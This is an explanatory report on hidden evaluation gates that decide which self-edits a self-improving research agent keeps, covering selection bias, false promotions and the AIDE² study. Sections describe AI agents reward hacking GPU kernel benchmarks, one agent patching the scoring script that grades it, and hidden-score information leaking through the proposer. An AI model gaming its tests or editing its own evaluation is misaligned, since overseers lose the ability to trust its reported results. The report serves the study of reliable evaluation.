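# Hidden evaluation sets as gates for self-improving research agents

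## What is a hidden evaluation gate, and why do self-improving agents use one?

A hidden evaluation gate is a fixed rule that decides whether a self-improving AI agent keeps a change to its own code, based on a test the agent cannot see. These gates appear mostly in work on research agents, AI systems that repeatedly propose, run and compare experiments to improve a measured result, such as the accuracy of a trained model or the running time of a program. Since about 2025, several groups have had such agents improve themselves. The language model inside the agent usually stays fixed while the agent rewrites its harness, the code around the model that controls prompts, memory, tools and search.

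Harness changes can matter a good deal. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let three language models rewrite their own harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the lowest-scoring of the three raised its pass rate from 15.1% to 36.0% on the tasks whose logs it could study, with no change to the model. But an edit that sounds sensible may do nothing, or may fix failures on one kind of task and cause them on another, and it is hard to tell which from reading the code. The loop therefore tests each edit, and it hides the test because an agent that could read the questions could raise its score by preparing only for them.

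### One round of the loop

A hypothetical research agent builds prediction models. Each task gives it a dataset, and it passes if its model reaches a required accuracy on fresh data. Version 7 is the incumbent, the current best version, which a candidate must beat. The hidden set contains 200 evaluation tasks that the gate uses and the agent under test cannot see. Version 7 passes 120 of them, or 60%.

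The round starts with the proposer, the part of the loop that writes candidate changes. It is usually a language model, and sometimes the incumbent itself. Here it reads version 7's logs from a separate collection of practice tasks, finds that the agent keeps running out of time because it retrains from scratch after every crash, and writes a patch that saves partial results. The loop runs the patched agent on the 200 hidden tasks with the same language model and spending limit as before, so that the effect of extra computing isn't mistaken for a better method. The candidate passes 126 tasks, or 63%. It solves 16 that version 7 failed and fails 10 that version 7 solved. Under the simplest rule, the gate accepts any candidate with a higher total than the incumbent's, so the patched agent becomes version 8, the new incumbent, and the next patch starts from its code. If it had passed only 118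 tasks, the loop would have discarded the patch and gone back to version 7.

Whether version 8 is actually better is another matter, since the 200 tasks only stand in for all the tasks of that kind. What the loop ought to raise is population performance, the expected score over the whole distribution of tasks that the hidden set samples. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, write this quantity as

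J(A) = E[V(A, t)], with the task t drawn from the distribution of user tasks,

where V(A, t) is the expected reward of agent A on task t. It has to be an expectation because the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. On their definition, adopting a modification c is reliable only if J(A with c) > J(A). A promotion that does not raise population performance is a false promotion, and version 8 could easily be one. If the patch made no difference, and each of the 26 tasks that changed hands were a coin flip, the candidate would still win by 16 to 10 or better about one time in six.

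Real gates vary in strictness. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) generate up to three candidates per round and promote the one with the highest validation score only if it beats the incumbent by more than 0.05. Version 8 would have failed that test, and so would a genuine improvement of three points. The Self-Harness gate requires a gain on at least one of the visible and hidden task sets and no loss on either. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating checkers of agents' work, reports a loop that accepted an edit if the average validation result rose, no single benchmark got worse and some regression checks passed. The loop used no significance test. In the more general framework of *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), the gate is a binary function that requires a candidate to run its modified code and do no worse than the starting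 harness on a held-out validation split. Read literally, this rule would let through a version that scores below its immediate predecessor.

### From proofs to benchmark scores

The idea of gating self-modification is older than language models. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than keeping the current code. Utility is typically the expected sum of future rewards, and the proof starts from axioms about the hardware, the initial program and what is known of the environment. Keeping the current code includes continuing the search, so the proof must take into account that the program might find a better rewrite later. This gate uses no test set and so has no sampling error, but the machine must pass over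 every improvement it cannot prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof from its axioms, and other proofs require more time or memory than it has.

For an agent built on a language model, proof is out of reach in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a testing tool that suits one setup and confuses the agent in another. Their system replaces the proof with a run on coding benchmarks. It does not keep only the winners, though. Every new agent that runs and can still edit a codebase goes into an archive, whatever its score, and the score affects how often the agent gets to be a parent. An agent with benchmark score α and n working children has the weight

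w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

A childless agent that solves half its tasks therefore has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth has a weight of about 0.05. Four working children would lower the first agent's weight to 0.1, which pushes the search towards parents it has not tried much. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, rose from 20% to 50%. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. A strict keep-or-revert gate would have discarded both, along with everything that came from them.

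Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that an agent's own score is a poor guide to which agent to modify next. Their system also keeps a tree of agents, but it favours parents with a high pooled pass rate, which is total passes divided by total attempts for the agent and all its descendants. For example, if an agent passes 4 of 10 tasks and its descendants pass 17 of 22, its pooled rate is 66%. It ranks above an agent that passes 6 of 10 but whose descendants pass 9 of 22, for a pooled rate of 47%. On two benchmarks, the pooled measure correlated with long-run improvement at 0.78 and 0.63, while the measures that earlier systems used reached 0.44 at most. Benchmark results are still the only evidence the system uses to choose parents.

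*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), released in March 2026, is the simplest version of the keep-or-revert loop. An agent edits a single file containing a small language model and its training code. It trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the model's validation bits per byte, a measure of how badly it predicts text, have gone down. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. It is not supposed to modify the evaluation code, which is in a second file. A person writes the agent's instructions, so the agent improves a training script rather than itself, but the loop is the same. However, the agent can see the metric, and it uses the same number to choose what to try next and which edits to keep. That number is also reported as the result in the morning.

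### What each set of data is for

A careful design uses separate data for each of those jobs. The agent may see and use its scores on the development set while it works; the practice tasks in the invented example belong to this set. The gate uses the hidden set. The audit set is only for measuring the outcome and never influences any proposal or promotion.

The development score is the easiest to inflate. The proposer reads the failures on that set and writes patches for them, so the score rises partly because the patches fit those particular tasks. The proposer can't do this with a hidden set. But the gate still picks candidates for scoring high on it, so a winner's score tends to include some luck (selection bias), and later candidates build on the results of earlier ones (adaptive dependence). Neither effect requires the agent to see a hidden task. Suppose that after 40 rounds the invented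 agent passes 71% of the hidden set and 66 of 100 audit tasks. The audit figure is the one to report because nothing in the loop has pushed it upward, although the set is small enough that the standard error is nearly five points. If someone then uses the audit set to choose between two versions, it becomes another hidden set, subject to the same selection bias.

The choice of data can change which method looks best. Chen and colleagues compared several harness-rewriting methods across five domains, with separate tasks for guiding the edits, for selection and for the final test. With one of their two models, a method called Meta-Harness averaged 60.7% on the guiding tasks and another, Agentic Harness Engineering, averaged 60.1%. On the test tasks, Meta-Harness averaged 46.5% and Agentic Harness Engineering 49.2%. Meta-Harness gained 6.1 points over the unmodified agent on the guiding tasks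 but only 2.3 on the test tasks.

Benchmarks for agents are small, so splitting them leaves few tasks in each set. *Veritas* divides 89 tasks from one benchmark into 43 for fitting, 19 for validation and 27 for testing. With 19 tasks, a single changed outcome moves the pass rate by more than five points. Perhaps for this reason, some loops have no audit set. Self-Harness uses the same held-out tasks to gate edits and to report its main results, such as a rise from 40.5% to 61.9% for the model MiniMax M2.5. Luck is unlikely to explain all of a gain that large, but it may explain some of it, because the same tasks helped choose the harness.

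### Hidden in what sense, and from whom

An evaluation can be hidden in several ways. The mildest hides only the labels, so the agent sees the full problem but not the answers. On SWE-bench, for instance, the agent reads the GitHub issue but not the private tests that grade its fix. Hiding the scores as well prevents the agent from submitting many answers and keeping whichever does best. A stricter method keeps whole tasks out of the search. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) splits its tasks at random into halves and uses only one half for proposals, selection and stopping.

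Even data that had no part in the search may be new in only one respect. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) describes a loop for agents that control robots. The loop ran for 15 rounds on 22 simulated tasks, using five starting conditions per task for its decisions. The researchers waited until the saved versions were final, then tested each from ten other starting conditions per task, for 220 episodes per version. These tests are good evidence that the gains hold from new starting conditions, but much weaker evidence that they hold on new tasks, because the loop had practised on all 22.

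An evaluation can be hidden from the agent under test, which solves the tasks, but not from the proposer, which rewrites that agent. The two may share a model and a harness, as they do in Self-Harness, but the loop can still give them different information. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent under test never sees the private tests, but a separate model receives them with their results, diagnoses the failure and suggests a new feature for the next rewrite. In principle, answers could reach the agent's code this way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and report that they found no sign of it when they inspected the logs and code changes by hand. They also took the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench and tested it on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. It scored 28.9%, against 14.2% for the initial agent, a gain that memorised SWE-bench answers would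 not explain.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, set a similar limit. The agent under test never sees its private grade, but the proposer reads the grades of all earlier candidates. The Self-Harness proposer gets failure patterns from the visible tasks only, plus summaries of edits it has already tried. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* is the strictest and passes no held-out scores or logs to the agents that rewrite the harness. This is possible because its held-out half is an audit set and isn't used to choose between candidates. A working gate cannot be quite so strict. If the proposer always edits the incumbent, it can tell whether its last candidate won from the code it receives next. With one-bit feedback, the proposer learns whether its candidate won but doesn't see the score.

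### Two questions about any gate

When a gate promotes a candidate, the measured gain may be due to chance, selection or the reuse of data. More hidden tasks or a stricter rule can help establish whether the gain is real on this kind of task, but a larger hidden set of the same kind doesn't help establish whether this kind of task is the right test. If every dataset in the invented example is small and clean, an agent that drops its checks for corrupted data may improve on the whole distribution of such datasets and still be worse for anyone whose data is messy.

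Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who build self-improving agents at the University of Cambridge, consider the second question more important. They think the test defines improvement and so limits how far the agent can improve. When they ran a long search with a fixed evaluation, it stalled because the candidates had all come to look about the same. They also point to two coding benchmarks from 2026: GPT-5.5 does better on DeepSWE, which rewrites tasks so that models cannot have memorised them, while Claude does better on FrontierCode, which tests whether a maintainer could merge the code. Gates built on these benchmarks could promote different agents even if each measured its own tasks accurately.

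## How does an agent behave over a long run when it keeps only what passes?

In September 2026, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that sells research agents, published a study of their system, AIDE². It ran a keep-or-revert loop that rewrote an AI research agent for eight days, trying 99 rewrites and keeping seven. The final agent outperformed the original, including on benchmarks not used in the run, though most of the gain came by step 47. The study also shows how much the proposer can learn about a grade that is hidden from the agent under test.

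### Two nested loops

AIDE² runs one search inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a task made up of existing code and a metric. It repeatedly edits the code, runs it and sees a score, which is the public signal. The agent continues until it has spent a fixed dollar budget for the task, which covers its language-model tokens and the cost of running its solutions. It then submits one solution it chooses, and the loop scores that solution on private data for the same task.

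An agent's grade is the mean of these private scores:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_t(x_t),

where T is the number of tasks, x_t is the solution that agent a hands in on task t, and r_t(x_t) is the private score of that solution. The loop runs each task several times and averages the results.

In the outer loop, the agent's own code takes the place of the task code, and g takes the place of the public signal. The proposer reads the earlier agents and their grades and rewrites the incumbent, and the loop grades the result. The incumbent after step k is simply the best agent so far:

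a*_k = the agent with the highest g among all those graded up to step k.

Any increase in g is therefore enough for promotion, with no required margin or significance test. The published algorithm grades each agent only once, so an incumbent with a lucky grade stays until another agent beats that grade. The fixed budget does prevent a rewrite from winning by using more resources. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) has a similar structure, with an outer research loop that writes new search mechanisms for an inner one.

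The tasks came from three families: training machine-learning models, writing heuristics for contest-style combinatorial problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents. Srikanth and colleagues chose a varied set so that general methods would help more than tricks for a single task. The starting agent was a stripped-down version of AIDE, an earlier agent for machine-learning engineering. It drafts solutions, repairs those that crash, and always builds on the highest-scoring one.

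The proposer was Weco's production agent, which the company's staff had developed over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents under test ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Grading a candidate costs much more than writing one, so it made sense to spend more on the writing. Each proposal edited the most recently accepted code, but the production agent, not the improved agents, wrote every proposal throughout the run.

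### Seven promotions in 99 proposals

The loop processed about one candidate rewrite every two hours. It promoted those at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built production agent scored 0.749 under the same grading. The 21 candidates after step 6 all failed, as did the 14 after step 85. Some of the failed candidates were too buggy to grade.

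Two more complete runs of the same protocol produced two and four promotions. The number of promotions is weak evidence by itself, because under a simple model in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), noise alone would produce about four promotions from 99 useless proposals. The size of the rise is stronger evidence. It was 0.075 over the main run, whereas Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small relative to the variation between runs.

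Individual promotions are harder to trust. The average step was 0.011, not far above the differences that the researchers attributed to noise, and at most one of the seven promotions could have cleared the 0.05 margin used in *When the Critic Falls Behind*. Grades are noisy because an agent's search takes a different course each time and the score of any given solution can also vary. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single lucky win by a worse agent can derail the search for better agents, because later proposals then edit that agent's code.

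A lucky grade can also block real improvements. Suppose an agent whose true score is 0.750 happens to score 0.760. A later rewrite with a true score of 0.757 is better, but it will usually score below 0.760 and be rejected.

### What the gate turned down

Many of the rejected proposals were respectable search methods. Across the three runs, the proposer tried keeping separate populations of solutions that occasionally exchange members, which scored 0.021 below the incumbent. A tournament in which a language model compared solutions in pairs scored 0.090 below, and a rule for deciding when to refine a solution and when to start again scored 0.078 below. Three variants of majority voting among solutions lost by at least 0.031. In its notes, the proposer repeatedly attributed the failure of such ensembles to the extra model calls, which used up money that could have paid for more search. The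 gate was useful here because an engineer could easily have adopted any of these methods on the strength of its reputation.

Other proposals were rejected by such small margins that some may well have been improvements. At least five proposals would sometimes have had the agent pass over its top-scoring solution, on the theory that the top score is often lucky. The best of them fell 0.007 short. A change to the exploration rate missed by 0.006, and a rule that treated frequent returns to one solution as a sign of overfitting missed by 0.004. The proposer can still read the code of rejected agents, so a good idea isn't necessarily lost, but the next rewrite starts from the incumbent without it.

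About a quarter of the graded rejects had beaten the incumbent on the public signal but lost on the private grade. A gate that used the public signal would have ranked them above the incumbent, so hiding the grade changed what the loop kept. Some of these candidates may not have overfitted, because when two agents are about equally good, either can easily win on one noisy measure and lose on another.

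### Tests on outside benchmarks

The private grade measures whether an agent's solutions hold up on fresh data for the same tasks, but not whether the agent is better on other tasks. Its final value is also the highest of many noisy grades, so it is probably too high. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested four agents on an audit set of four benchmarks that had never influenced the run.

ALE-Bench consists of long optimisation problems from AtCoder programming contests, and MLE-Bench consists of Kaggle machine-learning competitions. In FML-Bench, agents try to improve methods in realistic research codebases, on subjects such as privacy and continual learning. In the WeatherBench 2 test, they try to improve the numerical core of a physics-based weather model. The tests used ten runs for each of 10 ALE-Bench problems, and three runs for each of 22 MLE-Bench competitions, 18 FML-Bench tasks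 and one weather task. Higher scores are better, and the errors are one standard error of the mean.

| Benchmark and measure | Starting agent | Step-47 agent | Final agent (step 85) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest performance | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, percentile (0 to 1) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
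| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench, improvement (%) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. If the errors are independent, the margins range from about 2.6 standard errors on the weather task to more than seven on ALE-Bench. Lucky selection can't explain these gains, because the agents weren't selected for their scores on these benchmarks.

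The final agent's lead over the human-built agent is less clear. It is about one standard error on MLE-Bench and well under one on FML-Bench. The lead is large on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent scored slightly below the starting agent there, so it wasn't a demanding baseline.

The step-47 agent beat the final agent on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, both by less than one standard error. The final agent was clearly better only on ALE-Bench. The promotions at steps 63 and 85 raised the hidden grade, but nearly all the evidence that they helped elsewhere comes from ALE-Bench. Srikanth and colleagues expected some of this unevenness because the grade averages over a mixed set of tasks.

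The weather result is the most surprising, because the selection tasks included nothing like the weather task. The score measures improvement over the unmodified core, so it doesn't show how the result compares with leading forecasting systems. Both evolved agents found the same family of changes to the model's numerics in all three runs, while the starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution at most once. The gap in average scores therefore mostly reflects how often each agent found a solution of this kind.

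The gains also carried over to other language models. With $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash in the final harness scored 1858, against 1796 for the much stronger Claude Fable 5 in the starting harness. At this budget, however, 48 of the starting agent's ALE-Bench runs ended early because its prompts outgrew the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Some of the gain at this budget may come from avoiding this failure. On MLE-Bench, changing the harness changed Fable 5's score by no more than one standard error.

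All these outside results concern agents from one run, so they don't show how often another eight-day run would produce an agent this good. Such evidence is common. Of the 90 studies of recursive self-improvement that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, only 22% audited the results of two or more full runs.

Weco also has a commercial interest in the answer. All five researchers work there, and AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* lists two of them, Zhengyao Jiang and Yuxiang Wu, as its chief executive and chief technology officer. Weco sells a platform that optimises code against a customer's evaluation script, and its documentation lists agent scaffolds as a common use. The human-built baseline is also Weco's product. It scored above six other agents on FML-Bench, but the margins among the leaders were small relative to the noise, and the comparison omitted the agent that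 the benchmark's creators introduced with it. Other groups built the four outside benchmarks, so the results on them are more persuasive than the grade on Weco's own selection tasks.

The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), a newsletter that covered Weco's earlier announcement, described the run as beating two years of hand-tuning in about a hundredth of the time. That comparison is misleading because the hand-tuned system wrote every proposal in the run, so the result took eight days in addition to the two years.

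### What the promotions changed

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. On one ALE-Bench task, nearly all of its first 60 solutions descended from a single draft. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, including cautious edits, aggressive rewrites and simple, robust solutions. It usually picks a strategy with UCB1, a standard rule that favors strategies with high average results but gives a larger bonus to those with fewer trials. In 30% of steps it instead picks at random, with better odds for strategies that have produced high scores. Either way, it then extends the best solution found under the chosen strategy. Every five steps, it also tries to improve the best overall solution under a different strategy.

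The agent's memory changed as well. The starting agent put the full history of earlier solutions and their output into each drafting and improvement prompt, so the prompts kept growing. The final agent instead used a short summary of the original code and recent candidates. If at least 15% of candidates had bugs, it also included up to three recurring error messages. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically about 7 times smaller than the starting agent's on MLE-Bench and about 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent can run more search steps when money is the limit.

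The final agent also has safeguards against fragile solutions. One re-prompts the model when it returns almost no code. Another is meant to avoid choosing candidates with lucky high scores by penalising each candidate for its distance from the median of the top candidates. Srikanth and colleagues replayed this rule over the outside test runs and found that it had never changed which candidate was chosen, because the penalty preserves their order. Suppose the median is 0.70 and the penalty is half the distance. A candidate at 0.80 drops to 0.75 and one at 0.74 drops to 0.72, so the agent still chooses the first.

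The gate tests each rewrite as a whole, so a useless rule can get through alongside a change that helped. It can also get through if the rewrite passes by luck. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of the final agent drive its performance and which are left over from earlier steps. They add that the agent's complexity makes it harder to put into production.

### Reward hacking on GPU kernels

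*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of thousands of agent trajectories, identifies reward hacking as a central failure of loops that optimise code. Selection on a numerical grade could plausibly make reward hacking worse. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether it does on GPU kernels, small programs that carry out a model's basic operations on a graphics processor. None of the selection tasks had involved GPU kernels.

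Each agent rewrote kernels from the KernelBench benchmark and saw how fast they ran in isolation on a fixed input. The researchers then put the kernels into training code for a language model and two kinds of image model. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation and either crashed in training or lost more than half of that speedup. For example, a kernel that ran three times as fast in isolation but only 1.1 times as fast in training would count.

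The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for both the step-47 agent and the human-built agent, and 32% for the final agent. There were 38 pairs of kernels and training programs, so these percentages correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 pairs. The fall from 21 pairs to 12 is reasonable evidence of a change, though far from overwhelming. The final agent leads the human-built one by only three pairs.

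The test follows the design of *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark by four of the same five researchers. Its 30 programming tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each has a test suite that the agent can see and another that it can't, and the reward hacking gap is

Δ = s_val − s_test,

the pass rate on the visible suite minus the pass rate on the hidden one. *SpecBench* treats a positive gap as evidence that the agent gamed the visible tests.

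That reading is too strong for the kernel results. An agent may tune a kernel in good faith to the only input it has, and the kernel may then be slow on the inputs that arise in training. The user still loses the speedup, but the agent hasn't necessarily cheated. The rate of reward hacking can also fall because the agent finds fewer speedups, since a kernel that is no faster in isolation can't count as reward hacking.

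The Innermost Loop gave the fall as 63% to 34% in July and attributed it to the hidden grade. The September paper has the lower figures, but says that the rates do not identify which rewrites were responsible. One candidate is a fixed instruction in the final agent's code-writing prompts, which tells the model that a private split will decide its score and that it should prefer approaches that generalise. If this instruction caused most of the fall, a person could add it to any agent by hand. Testing whether the hidden grade mattered would require a second loop with a gate that used the public signal, which the study did not include.

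### Who can see the grade and who can change it

The private grade is hidden from the agent under test, but the proposer sees past grades. Its reviewer, which interprets results, also spends several steps exploring the files that an evaluation leaves behind.

Srikanth and colleagues derive the outer loop from the inner one by replacing the public signal with g, so g serves as the proposer's public signal. The inner loop has a private score to check whether gains on the public one are real, but the outer loop gets such a check only after it has run, from the outside benchmarks.

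Hiding the grades from the agent therefore doesn't stop information about the hidden data from reaching it through its code. If the proposer infers from past grades that some default setting does well on the private data, it can write that setting into the next version. The agent then benefits from the private scores without having seen them. The variety of tasks makes such tricks less useful, and the outside results make it unlikely that they explain most of the gain.

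The proposer could also change how the private scoring worked. One selection task had a faulty scoring script that crashed on every test case if a single one failed. The final agent contains a patch that prevents this, which the agent described as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode". Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

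The repair seems sensible, and a human engineer would probably have made it too. But it was part of a candidate, so an agent with the patch could earn partial credit where an earlier agent had received nothing for an equally good solution. Their grades were no longer comparable on that task. With 20 tasks, for example, raising one score from 0 to 0.6 would add 0.03 to the grade, which is 40% of the rise over the whole run. The study does not report how much the patch contributed. The patch can't account for the gains on the outside benchmarks, which had their own scoring.

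A harmful change to the scoring could have entered in the same way, and the gate would have promoted it if it raised g. It would be safer to keep the scoring script out of the candidate's reach and have the proposer report bugs to a person, who could fix the script and regrade the incumbent before the next comparison.

Anthropic used a stricter separation in an experiment with automated alignment researchers. It removed the training and test labels from the agent's working environment, and the agent sent its predictions to a remote server that returned a score. The agent couldn't access the labels or the scoring, but it could still learn from repeated submissions. Anthropic allowed unlimited submissions and reports that this made reward hacking worse. A cap on submissions suppressed the hacks only when it was very tight, at around 10 over hundreds of hours of work.

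### Can the improved agent run the loop?

An agent that is better at research might also be better at improving research agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this in what they call the ignition test. They started six new 50-step runs from the step-47 agent. The step-47 agent was also the proposer in three of them, and the human-built agent was the proposer in the other three. Everything else stayed the same.

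The final grades averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent as proposer and 0.782 with the human-built one. The step-47 agent's runs reached their final level after roughly 20 steps, and the human-built agent's runs after roughly 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to show a difference. More runs would have been too expensive, partly because each final agent would also need testing on the outside benchmarks.

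The ignition test is better designed than most. Of the 26 studies in the review by Chen, Zhu and Zheng that claim a better improvement procedure, only four compare an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points with the same budget. Without a common starting point, a larger gain might only mean that one proposer had an agent that was easier to improve. The ignition test avoids this problem. It showed no sign that the loop had produced a better proposer, but also no obvious loss, even though the loop had never selected the agent for proposing improvements.

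Both sets of runs ended close to 0.778, the grade at which the original run had stopped. The loop may have had little left to gain from the selection tasks and reached the kind of ceiling that *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) attributes to fixed tests. But 50 steps is a short run for a loop that once went 21 proposals without a promotion, and the grade might have kept rising in a longer run.

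## How can a set that the agent never sees influence what is selected?

Hidden tasks can shape an agent that never sees them, because the gate uses scores on those tasks to decide which edits to keep. After many rounds, the surviving code is whatever did well on those particular tasks. Some of that success reflects real improvement, since an edit that helps in general usually helps on the hidden set too, but some comes from luck, which leads to false promotions.

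*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false promotions to three sources. First, a gate that picks the best of several candidates in a round favours those with lucky scores. Second, when the gate runs tests over many rounds, some useless candidate will eventually pass. Third, when the loop builds later candidates on the results of earlier ones and tests them on the same tasks, the candidates come to depend on those tasks. Using fresh hidden tasks in every round would remove this last source, adaptive dependence, but not the other two.

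### Picking the best of several candidates

Suppose that a hidden set has 400 pass/fail tasks, and that an agent would pass 70% of all tasks of this kind. Its score depends on which 400 tasks are in the set, and the standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 400) = 0.023, or 2.3 points.

A single agent's score is correct on average, but the highest of many scores tends to be too high. Suppose the gate tests 100 candidates, all with a true pass rate of 70% and with independent errors. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the top-scoring candidate appears to pass about 75.7% of tasks, 5.7 points above its true rate. This excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.9 points for the best of three to 3.5 for the best of 10 and 7.4 for the best of 1,000.

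In practice the errors are rarely independent, because variants of one agent tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If the correlation between their scores were 0.75, the expected excess for the best of 100 would halve, to about 2.9 points.

Candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average amount by which the best-measured candidate's gain over the incumbent is overstated:

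overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ + E[c].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains within the round, and κ is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per candidate. On average, a fraction h² of a measured lead is real. The last term, c, is an error that all the candidates share, and it averages zero on a fresh hidden set. If the candidates are identical, h² is zero, which gives the 5.7 points above.

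Suppose instead that the true pass rates of 10 candidates vary as much as the noise does, so that both have a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The candidate with the highest measured score will then be about 5 points above the group's average, and about half of that lead will be real. It is still the right one to choose, but it would be a mistake to report its measured score as its performance.

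A gate that tests only one candidate per round has the same problem, because it keeps only the candidates that pass. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives an example in which a candidate is truly worse than the incumbent by e, and the noise has a standard deviation of e. The candidate will show a positive gain about 16% of the time, and in those cases the error averages 1.53e. If e is 2 points, that error is about 3 points, so the candidate looks about 1 point better than the incumbent when it is 2 points worse. The measured gains of accepted changes are therefore more biased when most proposals are harmful.

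### Testing over many rounds

A gate that retests both agents on new tasks and accepts any higher score would promote about half of the useless candidates. A stricter gate that also uses new tasks in every round, but accepts a useless candidate only 5% of the time, would still promote five out of 100 on average. Its chance of promoting at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. New tasks don't prevent this, because each round is another chance for a useless candidate to get lucky.

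AIDE² works differently. It grades each agent only once, so each candidate has to beat the highest grade so far. Luck then gets harder to repeat as the run goes on. If the candidates were all equally good and their grades were independent draws from one continuous distribution, each of the first k grades would be equally likely to be the highest. The kth grade would therefore set a new record with probability 1/k. The first grade is a record automatically, and the expected number of new records among the next 99 is

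1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

This matches the earlier figure of about four promotions from 99 useless proposals, and it doesn't depend on how noisy the grades are. The comparison with AIDE² was calculated for this report; Srikanth and colleagues don't report it. Under the model, about 11% of runs would make seven or more promotions, as the main run did. The two further runs made two and four promotions, so the three runs averaged 4.3. If all three were the same length, that is almost exactly the average expected from a loop that never improved anything.

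The timing of the promotions is only slightly more informative. Under the model, records become rarer over time, with 3.5 expected among the first 49 proposals and 0.7 among the last 50. The main run had five promotions among the first 49 and two among the last 50.

AIDE² doesn't fit the model exactly, for several reasons:

- The proposer edits the incumbent, so candidates inherit its strengths and weaknesses and are not independent draws.
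- The proposer reads earlier grades before deciding what to try.
- Buggy proposals receive no grade and can't set a record. This matters little, since even if 25 of the 99 had been buggy, the expected number would fall only to 3.9.
- Many rejected candidates scored far below the incumbent. Candidates that are truly worse set fewer records by luck than equally good ones do, so seven promotions may be more impressive than the model suggests.

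Luck alone could explain the 0.075 rise in the incumbent's grade only if the grades were very noisy. They would need a standard deviation of about 0.03 for the best of 100 equally good agents to score that far above the average. A count of promotions is weak evidence of improvement without outside tests like the four benchmarks.

### When good ideas run out

Even if a gate's error rate stays the same, its promotions can become less reliable during a run. Let π be the share of proposals that truly raise population performance. Let α be the gate's error rate, the chance that it accepts a proposal that doesn't, and let w be its power, the chance that it accepts one that does. Useful promotions then make up πw of all proposals, and false promotions make up (1 − π)α. The share of promotions that are false is

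(1 − π)α / [(1 − π)α + πw].

An error rate of 5% therefore doesn't mean that 5% of promotions are false. If no proposal is useful, all of them are.

For example, suppose that the candidate and the incumbent get different results on 13% of 400 hidden tasks. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 1.8 points. A gate that accepts any higher score will accept a 3-point improvement 95% of the time, and a useless change about 50% of the time if ties are ignored. A stricter gate that requires a lead of about 3 points will accept a useless change only 5% of the time, but it will accept a 3-point improvement only 51% of the time and a half-point improvement 9% of the time. The table gives the share of false promotions in each case.

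| Useful share of proposals | Any higher score, 3-point improvements | Stricter gate, 3-point improvements | Stricter gate, half-point improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26% | 6% | 27% |
| 20% | 68% | 28% | 69% |
| 5% | 91% | 65% | 91% |

A long run is likely to get worse in both respects, because useful proposals become rarer and the remaining improvements get smaller. A gate that was reliable in the first week could promote mostly noise in the third, even if its rule stays the same.

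The logs of AutoSOTA contain some evidence of this decline. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the code and data for a published AI paper, reproduces the main result, and then repeatedly edits the code to beat it. The system produced improved versions for 105 papers, at about five hours per paper. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) analysed its public logs and found that 70% of edits helped in the first two iterations, but only 43% from the sixth iteration on. The average gain from the edits that helped fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

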